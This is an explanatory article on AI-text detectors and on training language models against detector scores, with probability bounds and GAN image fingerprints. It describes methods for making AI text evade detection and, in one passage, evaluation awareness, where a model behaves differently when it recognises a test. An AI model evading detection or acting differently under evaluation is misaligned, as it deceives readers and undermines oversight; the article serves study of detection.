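# What happens when detectable differences between AI and human output are used as training targets

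## What a detectable difference is and how training can use it

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. They write fluent prose, but it still differs from people's in ways that software and practised readers can detect. Companies sell detectors that use these differences to estimate whether an AI wrote a text. A developer can also use a detector's score in training to push a model towards output that looks human. The difference might then vanish, turn up somewhere else in the text, or survive.

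A *signature* is any measurable property that separates model output from human output better than chance, and a *detector* is a rule or model that scores how likely an output is to come from an AI. Here is an invented news item in the manner of a chatbot:

> The Saturday market is more than a place to buy vegetables; it is a testament to the town's vibrant spirit. Local growers play a crucial role in bringing people together, and their efforts have significantly shaped the community. "We are proud of what we have built," notes one stallholder. As the market looks to the future, one thing is clear: its best days are still ahead.

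### What a detector can use

Some detectors run a passage through a reference language model and record how probable each word was, given the words before it. After "play a crucial", for example, "role" is close to certain. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes as roughly how surprising a text is to a particular model. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Among related methods, GLTR measures each word's probability and its rank among the model's guesses, Fast-DetectGPT measures how often the chosen words are the locally best ones, and Binoculars measures how far related models agree about the text (*AEyeDE*, 2026).

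Low perplexity is evidence of AI authorship, but people write predictable prose too. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them.

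A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Its developers collect human and AI texts and adjust a neural network until its output separates the two groups. On the market item, the network might respond to the even sentence lengths, to "We are" where a stallholder would probably say "We're", or to some unnamed combination of properties. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists several properties that a program can count directly, including the ratio of distinct words to total words, mean sentence length, contractions and first-person pronouns. A network can learn many others, which helps it on familiar material but can hurt it elsewhere, because some of them may be peculiar to its training examples.

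Other differences are habits that a reader can name. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, paid people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI and to explain their verdicts. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing work was wrong about one article. Readers without that experience did little better than chance. The experienced readers pointed to stock vocabulary ("vibrant", "crucial", "significantly", "testament"), vaguely optimistic endings, and verbs such as "notes" where a journalist would write "says", all of which appear in the market item.

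Language models can now do this kind of reading themselves. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of human ones, matching Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained classifier. The models also identified habits in each developer's models: balanced antitheses and no serial comma for OpenAI's GPT; spaced dashes and quiet endings for Anthropic's Claude; and stacked adjectives and stock clichés for Gemini.

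A nameable habit distinguishes AI writing only in comparison with a particular body of human writing, though. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared the reasons that Vermont students and Wikipedia editors gave for suspecting AI. Students cited neutrality and lack of emotion, while editors cited enthusiasm and promotional tone. Some habits are also informative only across many texts. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the share of clinical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, to almost one in five in 2025. This is good evidence about the collection as a whole but very weak evidence about any single paper.

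### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each text a score and count it as AI-written when the score passes a threshold. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the general form. Lowering the threshold catches more AI texts but also wrongly flags more human ones. Researchers summarise this trade-off in two main ways. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the share of AI texts caught when the threshold is set to wrongly flag only a certain share of human texts, often 1%.

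A detector can have a reasonable AUROC and still catch few AI texts at a low false positive rate. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven detectors on unfamiliar material. LogRank, a word-probability method, had an AUROC of 0.78, but it caught only 9% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate and 50% at a 10% rate. The table divides 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts into four score bands to match those figures. The split between the lower two bands is invented.

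| Score band | Human texts | AI texts | Chance that an AI text in this band outranks a random human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 90 | 99.5% |
| High | 90 | 410 | 94.5% |
| Middle | 400 | 400 | 70% |
| Low | 500 | 100 | 25% |

Ties within a band count as half. Averaging the last column over the AI texts gives an AUROC of 0.09 × 0.995 + 0.41 × 0.945 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.78. But a school that tolerates one wrongful accusation per hundred honest essays can act only on the highest band, so it misses 910 of the 1,000 AI texts. Much of the AUROC comes from the 410 texts in the next band, which the school could catch only by accusing 100 of every 1,000 honest students. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) criticizes AUROC more generally for giving equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates at which nobody could use the detector.

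A modest fall in AUROC can accompany a large fall in the share of texts a detector catches at a low false positive rate. On *ARB*, a benchmark of matched human and AI texts (Perrone and Romano, 2026), Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 on text straight from a language model and 0.874 on human text that a model had rewritten. At a 1% false positive rate, the share it caught fell from 91.2% to 30.8%.

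A detector with a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text can also have a much higher rate on other text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested a Pangram model with its threshold set for 1% on benchmark text and found rates of 4.5% on English-only web pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones, though its method overstates the rate somewhat. Flags are also less reliable when AI text is rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, about 16% of its flags are correct.

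### From a score to a training signal

Asking a model to write like a person does little to make its text harder to detect. When Tufts and colleagues added such an instruction to their prompts, detection barely changed, and in some cases it increased slightly. Training has a larger effect because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

The most direct method is to use the detector's AI score as a *loss*, a number that training drives down. If the detector is a neural network, calculus gives a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight in the generating model moved slightly. An optimiser shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. A discriminator, which is a detector trained alongside the generator, typically supplies its training signal this way. The method suits images because their pixels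 vary continuously. It is harder to use with text because a model must pick whole words, and a gradient can't pass through a choice between separate words such as "vibrant" and "busy". Approximations exist, but experimenters often choose a method that needs no gradient from the detector.

Reinforcement learning is one such method. The model writes some answers, the detector scores each one, and the score is used as the reward. An update then makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward ones less probable. Training needs only the score, so the detector can be a commercial service whose inner workings are hidden. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) used the "human-ness" scores of open-source and commercial detectors as the reward.

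Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from ranked pairs. For each prompt there is a preferred text y⁺, say the one that a detector rates as more human, and a rejected text y⁻. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to text y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when π(y)/π₀(y) rises more for the preferred text than for the rejected one. The detector can score all the texts before training starts. Training uses only which text in each pair is preferred, so the size of the gap between their scores has no effect. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) used DPO to move models' writing style away from what detectors recognise.

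Any of these methods can ruin the prose. A detector that treats low perplexity as the mark of a machine will give a string of random words an excellent human score. The common safeguard is a *KL penalty* (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), a cost that keeps a model in training close to the model it started from. In reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximise becomes the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

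where r(y) is the reward. Suppose the starting model would give a certain answer one time in 1,000 and the trained model gives it one time in 10. The logarithm of that hundredfold rise is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer carries a cost of 0.46, which its reward has to cover. DPO has the same β in its loss, where it plays a similar part. The setting affects what an experiment can show. Under a heavy penalty a signature may survive only because the model could not move far enough to lose it, and under a light one the signature and the quality of the writing may go together.

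### The claim and the evidence that would settle it

The claim examined here is that training on a reliable signature tends to erase it. Based on their experiments, Nicks and colleagues advised against continuing to rely on detectors of AI text. Yet in late 2026, Desai and colleagues could still detect nearly all text written entirely by AI. The two findings are compatible if the developers of released models have not trained hard against these differences, but they conflict if the developers have tried and failed.

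A familiar wording of Goodhart's law, quoted by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart. The law predicts that a detector's score will stop tracking machine authorship once it becomes a training target. The claim about erasure is stronger and predicts that the underlying difference will disappear.

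That gap is why "the detector stopped working" is an incomplete result. A signature can meet one of three ends:

- **Erased:** no detector finds a difference. The evidence would be a detector retrained on the new outputs, with plenty of text to work on, that still has an AUROC near 0.5 and catches about 1% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. The finding stays provisional, because a better detector may come along. Only a total variation distance of zero (the largest difference in probability that the two sources assign to the same event) would rule one out.
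- **Displaced:** the scored signature goes but another appears. The detector used in training falls to chance while a retrained or different detector still separates the texts. If a model learns to avoid "testament" and "crucial", a word list will find nothing, and the sentence rhythm may still give the text away.
- **Retained:** the scored signature stays. The original detector keeps working on outputs from the trained model. For this to mean much, the experimenters must show that training really pushed on the signature, for example with a score that improved for a while and then levelled off under a moderate KL penalty.

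If a second detector succeeds after training, it may have found a new habit or an old one that nobody had scored. To tell whether displacement occurred, researchers also need to run that detector on the model's outputs from before training, a step that is easy to forget.

An AUROC below 0.5 can also mislead, because the detector's scores may still separate AI text from human text. Perrone and Romano report an AUROC of 0.210 for an older classifier, BERT-Defense, on text straight from language models. Reversing its scores would give a detector with an AUROC of 0.79. Similarly, if a model is trained until a detector rates its output as *more* human than human writing, those unusually high ratings can be used to identify the output.

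### Why anyone would train on a difference

The best-known motive for this training is to make AI text pass as human. For that purpose, shifting the detectable difference elsewhere works as well as removing it, as long as the people checking the text keep using the old detector.

A developer may instead want better writing and treat the signature as a stand-in for what readers dislike. Less use of words like "vibrant" and "testament" would be welcome, but the stand-in is imperfect, so training on it risks over-optimisation (raising a score past the point where it still tracks what it was meant to measure). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that predicts quality may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Some signatures are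 also good writing habits. In the study by Desai and colleagues, flagging gaps in the evidence and avoiding invented specifics were among the habits that helped identify GPT's news articles. Training those habits away would make the articles harder to detect but worse.

The remaining motive is to make tests of AI systems more realistic. Developers put models into staged situations to see how they behave, but a model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use whether or not it says so, may behave differently in a test. Here the test material needs to look real, and the model under test is the detector. A developer could train a generator of test scenarios until the scenarios resemble ordinary use. Displacement helps little here, because the model under test can respond to any cue that remains.

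## What probability theory says about telling two sources apart

A detector can fail because it is badly built or because the text holds too little evidence. Probability theory separates these cases by giving the lowest error that any possible detector could reach for two given sources. It therefore also shows how much training would have to change before no detector could find a signature.

### The best possible detector

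Suppose a human source and an AI source each produce texts at random, with probabilities P_H(x) and P_A(x) of producing a given text x. Nobody could measure these probabilities in practice, but suppose the detector has them, and that each source is equally likely to have written the text at hand. Schnell explains that the best rule is then to choose the source with the higher probability of producing that text.

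Suppose 50% of human texts and 60% of AI texts end with a sentence about the future, and the sources differ in no other way. The best detector labels texts with this ending "AI" and all others "human". It mislabels the 50% of human texts that have the ending and the 40% of AI texts that lack it, so its average error is 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The same reasoning works for any two sources. At each text the rule errs only when the less likely source was the real one, so the lowest possible average error is

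½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = ½ (1 − TV)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap in probability over any event. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, also gives it in an equivalent form, as half the sum of |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|. In the example the event is "the text has the feature", TV is 0.1, and the formula returns the same 45%.

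When TV is zero, the sources are identical and no detector can do better than guessing. The error reaches zero only when TV is 1. Schnell points out that this requires the sources to have no possible texts in common, but ordinary prose rarely meets this condition.

A detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can never exceed the TV distance between the two sources, so it gives a lower bound on that distance. For the Gemini model that Desai and colleagues tested, the difference in rates was about 0.97. The TV distance between those two bodies of text was therefore at least that large, far from the zero that would mean the differences had been erased.

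A failing detector gives no such information about TV. Garland notes that a classifier stuck at 50% accuracy may just be a poor classifier. Watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's output, is an extreme case. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, describes watermarks that no efficient algorithm can detect without a secret key, even though marked and unmarked outputs differ statistically.

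### How the distance limits AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the distance into a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, the true positive rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't go above 1. On a graph of one rate against the other, this ceiling starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under it gives

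AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.595. At a TV of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.875. For a detector to catch 90% of AI texts while falsely flagging only 1% of human texts, the TV must be at least 0.89.

The best detector often does worse than this ceiling. For the feature with rates of 50% and 60%, the best detector's AUROC is 0.55. If a school allowed 1% false positives, the detector could flag only one in fifty of the texts with the feature. It would then catch 1.2% of AI texts, compared with a ceiling of 11%.

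Two other sources would also have a TV of 0.1 if one AI text in ten contained a phrase that no person would write, one human text in ten contained something that the AI never writes, and the remaining texts were indistinguishable. Here the AUROC does reach 0.595, and the detector catches 10% of AI texts without flagging any human texts. A rare giveaway is therefore far more useful for accusing individuals than a small difference in how often a common habit appears, even when the TV is the same.

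Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detection will become harder as models improve. This conclusion rests on their stated assumption that more advanced models come closer to human text, which they support with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks to imitate artificial sequences of three symbols, and the exact total variation distance fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared GPT-2 models of four sizes with the web text that GPT-2 imitates. There are too many possible passages to count, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated distance again fell as the models grew.

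The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Merging words into groups can hide differences but can't create them, so each estimate is only a lower limit on the true distance and can fall even when that distance stays the same. GPT-2 is also a base model, trained only to predict text, so the result doesn't directly apply to instruction-tuned assistants.

### Many texts from the same source

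All of this concerns one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that people often have more than one text to judge from. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If all n texts come from one source and are independent, the best detector compares the probability of the whole collection under each source. For the example feature, this means counting how many texts have it.

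The count averages 50 among 100 human texts and 60 among 100 AI texts, and in both cases it typically differs from its average by about 5. The best rule is to label the texts "AI" when the count is 56 or more, which is wrong about 16% of the time. With 400 texts, the averages are 200 and 240. The gap between them is four times as large, but the spread only doubles, to about 10, so the error rate falls to about 2%.

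| Texts available | Average error | AUROC | Share of AI sources caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.55 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 2% | 0.998 | just over 95% |

In general, the distance between two collections of n texts is

TV(n) = 1 − exp(−nC + smaller terms)

where C, the Chernoff information, is above zero whenever the sources differ at all. For the example feature C is about 0.005, so in the long run the error halves with roughly every 137 further texts. Only identical sources have a C of zero. A faint signature is therefore safe from a reader who has one essay, but it isn't safe from a reader with unlimited independent text.

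According to Chakraborty and colleagues, reaching an AUROC of a takes on the order of log(1/(1 − a))/TV² texts. Suppose a developer trained the model until the feature appeared in 55% of its texts instead of 60%. That would halve the gap between the model's writing and human writing. The difference would still be detectable, but because TV is squared, a reader would need four times as many texts, or 400 for a 16% error and 1,600 for 2%.

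The formula is too pessimistic for a rare giveaway. If one AI text in ten contains a phrase that no person writes, fewer than 1% of AI accounts will write 44 posts without using it.

### When the texts are not independent

The table assumes that, once the source is fixed, whether one text has the feature doesn't change the probability that the next one does. Texts written from one prompt or on one topic often break this assumption. In the extreme case, 400 texts might come in batches of ten in which either every text has the feature or none does. They would then be only as informative as 40 independent texts, and the error would be about 26% instead of 2%. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers milder dependence. It adds terms that grow with the size of the linked groups and the strength of the links, so detection remains possible but takes more text.

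Differences between human writers are a more lasting obstacle to telling the sources apart. Suppose half of all people use the feature in 40% of their texts and the other half use it in 60%. The human average is still 50%, and a single text is as informative as before. But half the writers now match the AI rate, so this feature can't distinguish them from the AI, however many of their texts are collected. As the collection grows, the average error approaches 25% and gets no lower.

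Ghosal and colleagues report a related objection, that the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues treats human writing as one "monolithic" distribution. The objection also applies to the many-text theorem, which does the same. Schnell instead treats each source as a family of sources, because a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language don't share one distribution, and a model's output changes with its version and prompt. On this account, good separation between one human source and one AI source is weak evidence about untested pairs.

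Garland works out the consequences for universities, where a marker usually doesn't know how each student writes. Suppose 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of honest essays on average. If the university insists that no student face more than a 1% risk of being wrongly flagged, and the student closest to the AI is 0.05 away, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these inputs for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The limits hold even if AI models never improve, and a better detector can't remove them. Drafts, oral questions or a file of the student's earlier work could help, because they add evidence that a single essay lacks.

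More text also makes differences unrelated to authorship easier to detect. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined a Russian corpus in which no source supplied both human and AI texts. A baseline given only the source's identifier reached a median AUROC of 1.0000, slightly above the 0.9973 of a model using 22 stylistic features. With enough documents, a detector could separate such collections by their formatting alone. A language model trained against that detector might learn a website's quirks and little about how people write.

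Finally, AI output may be partly human-like. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, point to stock sentences such as "Thank you for your letter", which people and machines both write. They model an AI text as a mixture in which a share α of the sentences comes from the human distribution. If the sentences are independent, the number needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/(1 − α)², so a text that is half human-like must be four times as long as one with no human-like sentences.

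### Rewriting towards a human target

The many-text result describes the effect of adding evidence while the distance stays fixed. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, study how quickly repeated rewriting could shrink that distance when the amount of evidence is fixed. Their paper is purely theoretical and models a text as a fixed number of sentences, each with a finite list of acceptable phrasings. Each step picks a sentence at random and redraws its phrasing, using probabilities from a scoring language model. A parameter β controls how strongly the process favours probable phrasings, and a separate rule may reject some changes. If permitted changes can eventually turn any version of the text into any other, the influence of the starting version gradually fades and the process settles into a target distribution.

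The rewriting process approaches the target distribution at a geometric rate. After k attempted rewrites, the total variation distance (TV) from the target is at most a constant times e^(−γk), where the spectral gap γ measures how freely the process moves among the permitted versions. Strict rules about which changes to accept make γ smaller. In the simplest case, where the choice of one sentence doesn't affect the scores of the others, the upper bound on TV for n sentences is n·e^(−τk/n), where τ is the share of changes the rule accepts. For a text of 20 sentences, about 150 attempts bring this bound down to 0.01 if the rule accepts every change, and about 300 if it accepts half.

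These figures measure the distance to the target, which the paper only assumes matches human writing. Its main result assumes that a single value of β describes human writing exactly, on every subject. The error in estimating that value from human examples shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. However, one number is unlikely to capture everything that separates people from a scoring model.

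A second version drops the single β and learns a rewriting rule from human answers to the same prompt. The number of examples its guarantee requires grows with the number of possible rewrites of the text, and twenty sentences with five phrasings each have about 95 trillion possible rewrites. The guarantee also requires that at least one candidate rule leave the human distribution unchanged. Neither version changes the order or boundaries of the sentences, so in practice a machine-like way of arranging an argument would survive any amount of rewriting.

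The example feature shows how this result fits with the many-text one. Suppose each round of rewriting halved the gap, taking the AI rate from 60% to 55% and then to 52.5%. To keep the error at 16%, a reader would need 100 texts, then 400, then 1,600. If the target were slightly wrong and the rate settled at 51%, the number would stop rising at 10,000. No teacher has nearly that many texts from one student, but a company that can sample a model at will could easily collect them.

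### Whether training closes the distance

The theorems on detection take the distance as given, and the rewriting theorem builds the human target into its assumptions. None of them establishes that training a language model brings the distance to zero, and researchers disagree about whether it would. Chakraborty and colleagues think an exact match would be very difficult because people are so varied. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) treats convergence as the intended goal of training. It relies on Pinsker's inequality,

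TV ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's text from human text. Training a model to predict human text reduces this quantity, and if it reached zero, TV would too. The inequality offers no reason to think that it does reach zero.

Two papers give partial support for convergence. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) argues that if a neural network can tell a model's output from real text, someone can use that network to build a larger model with a lower prediction loss. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extended the idea to detectors that read k tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. They proved that minimising the ordinary prediction loss at a suitable model size, without first finding a detector, yields a model whose output no detector up to a chosen size can separate from the training data by more than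 a chosen margin.

The proof has demanding conditions. It covers recurrent networks, an older design than that of current chatbots, and assumes that training finds the true minimum. The resulting model may also need exponential computing time, and Cao and Vempala give an example where this looks unavoidable. A person can multiply some large primes and write down the product followed by its factors, and a small program can check the answer. A model given only the product must factor it to continue the line, which is believed to be intractable for large numbers. The theorem concerns closeness to the training data, so it guarantees nothing about a model after instruction tuning has moved it away from that data.

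Even when prediction training pushes a model towards human text, the push can be very weak. Correcting the example feature from 60% to 50% would lower the model's loss by about 0.02 per text, in natural-logarithm units, or 0.00004 per word for a 500-word text. Yet a reader with 400 texts would identify the source 98% of the time from the same difference. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay on forecasting, argues that under reasonable assumptions, halving the avoidable part of a model's loss would roughly double how long a judge needs to tell it from a person.

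Training on a detector's score applies much stronger pressure, but only to what that detector measures. A fixed detector with a set threshold tracks just one of the events that count towards TV. Suppose training brings the forward-looking ending down from 60% to 50% and, as a side effect, raises some other habit from 50% to 65%. A detector that looks only at endings falls to chance, while TV has risen from 0.1 to at least 0.15. The same applies to prompts. Schnell observes that an interrogator who chooses the questions can look for those on which person and machine differ most, so a model trained to sound human in essays might still be detectable in conversation.

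Both this kind of displacement and a training run that closes every gap are mathematically possible. A detector that kept learning would at least start to detect the new habit, and training would then discourage that too. Generative adversarial networks are based on this idea.

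## Generative adversarial networks: training against a detector that keeps learning

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator turns random numbers into an output, usually an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real training data rather than the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does. The mathematics applies to any kind of output, but most of the experimental evidence comes from images.

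### The game and its equilibrium

Let p(x) be the probability that the real source produces an output x, and q(x) the probability that the generator does. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V = (average of log D(x) over real outputs) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated outputs)

Updates to the discriminator raise V, and updates to the generator lower it. If the generator stays fixed for a moment, each output x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)), and the value of D(x) that makes this largest is

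D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is the chance that x is real when both sources are equally common. It is above ½ exactly where the real source is the likelier one, so it gives the same verdicts as the best possible detector. Putting D* back into V gives

V* = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from an even mixture of the two. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and it reaches its maximum of log 2 when they have no outputs in common. When the discriminator is optimal, lowering V* therefore brings the generator closer to the real source. At the minimum, q equals p, D* is ½ everywhere, and the total variation distance is zero, so no signatures remain.

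Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and each update adjusts the probabilities q(x) directly, in small steps. V* is a convex function of q, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Real training breaks all three conditions. A generator has a limited number of weights, and adjusting them can change q only in certain ways. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once per generator update, because training it to its optimum every time would be too slow and would overfit a finite dataset. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that a discriminator short of its optimum gives only a lower bound on the divergence. The generator can then lower V without getting closer to the real data.

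### A fixed detector and a retrained one

The feature from the previous section, a closing sentence about the future, appears in 50% of human texts and 60% of AI texts. The optimal discriminator scores a text with this ending at 50/(50 + 60), or 0.45, and a text without it at 50/(50 + 40), or 0.56.

Suppose a developer freezes this detector, which is the best possible one for the starting model, and uses its score as a reward. A text without the ending always gets a higher reward than a text with it, so training keeps lowering the ending's rate after it passes 50%. If nothing else constrains training, the rate ends near zero. The total variation distance has then grown from 0.1 to about 0.5, and the missing ending has become a new sign of AI text. A reader who labels every text without the ending "AI" catches nearly all the AI texts but also wrongly flags half the human ones.

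A KL penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't make it stop at the human rate. If the ending lowers the reward by c and the penalty has weight β, training to the optimum multiplies the starting odds of the ending, which are 1.5 to 1, by e^(−c/β). A ratio c/β of about 0.41 brings the rate to 50%, a ratio of 1 to 36%, and a ratio of 2 to 17%. To choose the correct ratio, the developer would already have to know the human rate.

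A retrained detector gets the human rate from its examples. Its scores depend on how often the model currently uses the ending:

| Current AI rate | Score with the ending | Score without it | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.56 | Lowers the rate |
| 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 | Lowers the rate |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.45 | Raises the rate |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 | Raises the rate |

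Once the rate falls below 50%, the detector switches its classification and training pushes in the opposite direction. This is the main reason to expect that a detector that keeps learning could remove a difference that a fixed detector would only shift.

Even so, at equilibrium the model matches human output only in what the discriminator evaluates at one time. Suppose again that half of all people use the ending in 40% of their texts and the other half in 60%. A discriminator that scores single texts can't use the ending to distinguish people from a model that uses it in 50% of its texts. But among 400 texts from one source, the model will have about 200 such endings and a person about 160 or 240. Removing that difference would require a discriminator that evaluates many texts from the same source together.

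### Why training often misses the equilibrium

The table assumes small steps. If the developer instead trains the generator to its limit against each version of the discriminator, the rate goes from 60% to 0%, then to 100%, then back to 0%, and never settles. An equilibrium exists in this example, but the training procedure cycles around it. Other games may have no stable pair of networks. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) compares them to rock, paper, scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some other choice. The paper proves that an approximate equilibrium exists when the generator is large enough, but adds that ordinary gradient training may not find it.

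A very good discriminator can also leave the generator with almost no gradient to follow. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator can score all of them close to zero, and small changes to an image then barely affect its score. Goodfellow and colleagues dealt with this by training the generator to raise log D, where D is the discriminator's score, instead of lowering log(1 − D). The equilibrium is the same, but when D is 0.01 the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw output is 99 times as strong. The convergence proof still needs an optimal discriminator, though. When real and generated outputs never coincide, an optimal discriminator scores 1 on every real output and 0 on every generated one, and *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) notes that such constant scores cause trouble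 in practice.

The best-known failure is *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output found in the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues described an extreme version called "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it can turn many different random inputs into the same image. That image might look entirely real, so only the repetition would show that it was generated. Updating the discriminator lowers the repeated image's score, but the generator may then switch to repeating another image.

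Arora and colleagues showed that limited variety can escape detection even when training goes well. They considered a generator that only picks at random from a stored list of m real images. They proved that once m exceeds p/ε² times a constant and a logarithmic factor, where p is now the number of weights in the discriminator, no discriminator of that size can separate the list from the full range of real images by more than a margin ε. A network with p weights can express only so many meaningfully different rules, so with enough images on the list, the average score on the list is close to the average over all real images for all of those rules at once.

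For a discriminator with a million weights and a margin of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images. Practically every new photograph is missing from a list of that length, or of any length, so the total variation distance between the list and the real source is essentially 1, the maximum. Showing the discriminator more real photographs wouldn't help, because the limit comes from its size. A person could still find the signature by comparing outputs with each other, because a sample of about 12,000 images from the list of 100 million has an even chance of containing two that are identical.

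### Fingerprints in GAN images

Arora and colleagues wrote that the generator usually "wins" in practice, meaning that the discriminator ends up doing little better than guessing. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* that the generator "never wins against the discriminator". Their experiment did not depend on how well the training discriminator had done, because they trained a new classifier on finished images.

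"CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now" (2020) describes an ordinary image classifier trained on 720,000 pictures, some real and some generated by ProGAN, a GAN from 2017. The classifier was tested on eleven generators and scored by average precision, a ranking measure for which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It scored 100% on new ProGAN images, 99.6% on StyleGAN and 84.5% on BigGAN. It also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which was released after the paper was first written. Adversarial training had therefore left differences that a new classifier could find easily, and many of the same differences appeared in images from generators it had not been trained on.

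The classifier also scored about 98% on two generators trained to match reference images without a discriminator, but only 70.5% on SAN, a network that increases the resolution of existing pictures. All eleven generators build an image by alternating learned filters with steps that enlarge the image, and their shared signature probably comes from that design. For most generators, the signature had little to do with how good the images looked, so fixing visible flaws wouldn't necessarily have removed it.

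The enlarging steps leave a measurable trace. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine, and in photographs the power of these patterns falls steadily towards the finest ones. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) found that in generated images the power levelled off instead. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) explained why in *Watch your Up-Convolution*. Many generators double the size of a grid by inserting zeros between its values and then running a small learned filter over the result. The zeros create copies of the coarse patterns at fine scales, and a 3×3 filter is too small to remove them. A simple classifier that used only the power at each scale identified generated faces with 100% accuracy in two collections, but its accuracy was only 85% on single frames from a collection of deepfake videos.

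Durall and colleagues then tried to remove the trace through training. They added a loss that compared the power spectrum of generated images with the average for 1,000 real ones, and they added three layers of larger 5×5 filters after the last step that enlarges the image. The spectra of the new images came close to those of real photographs. This looks like a clear case of a signature disappearing once it becomes a training target.

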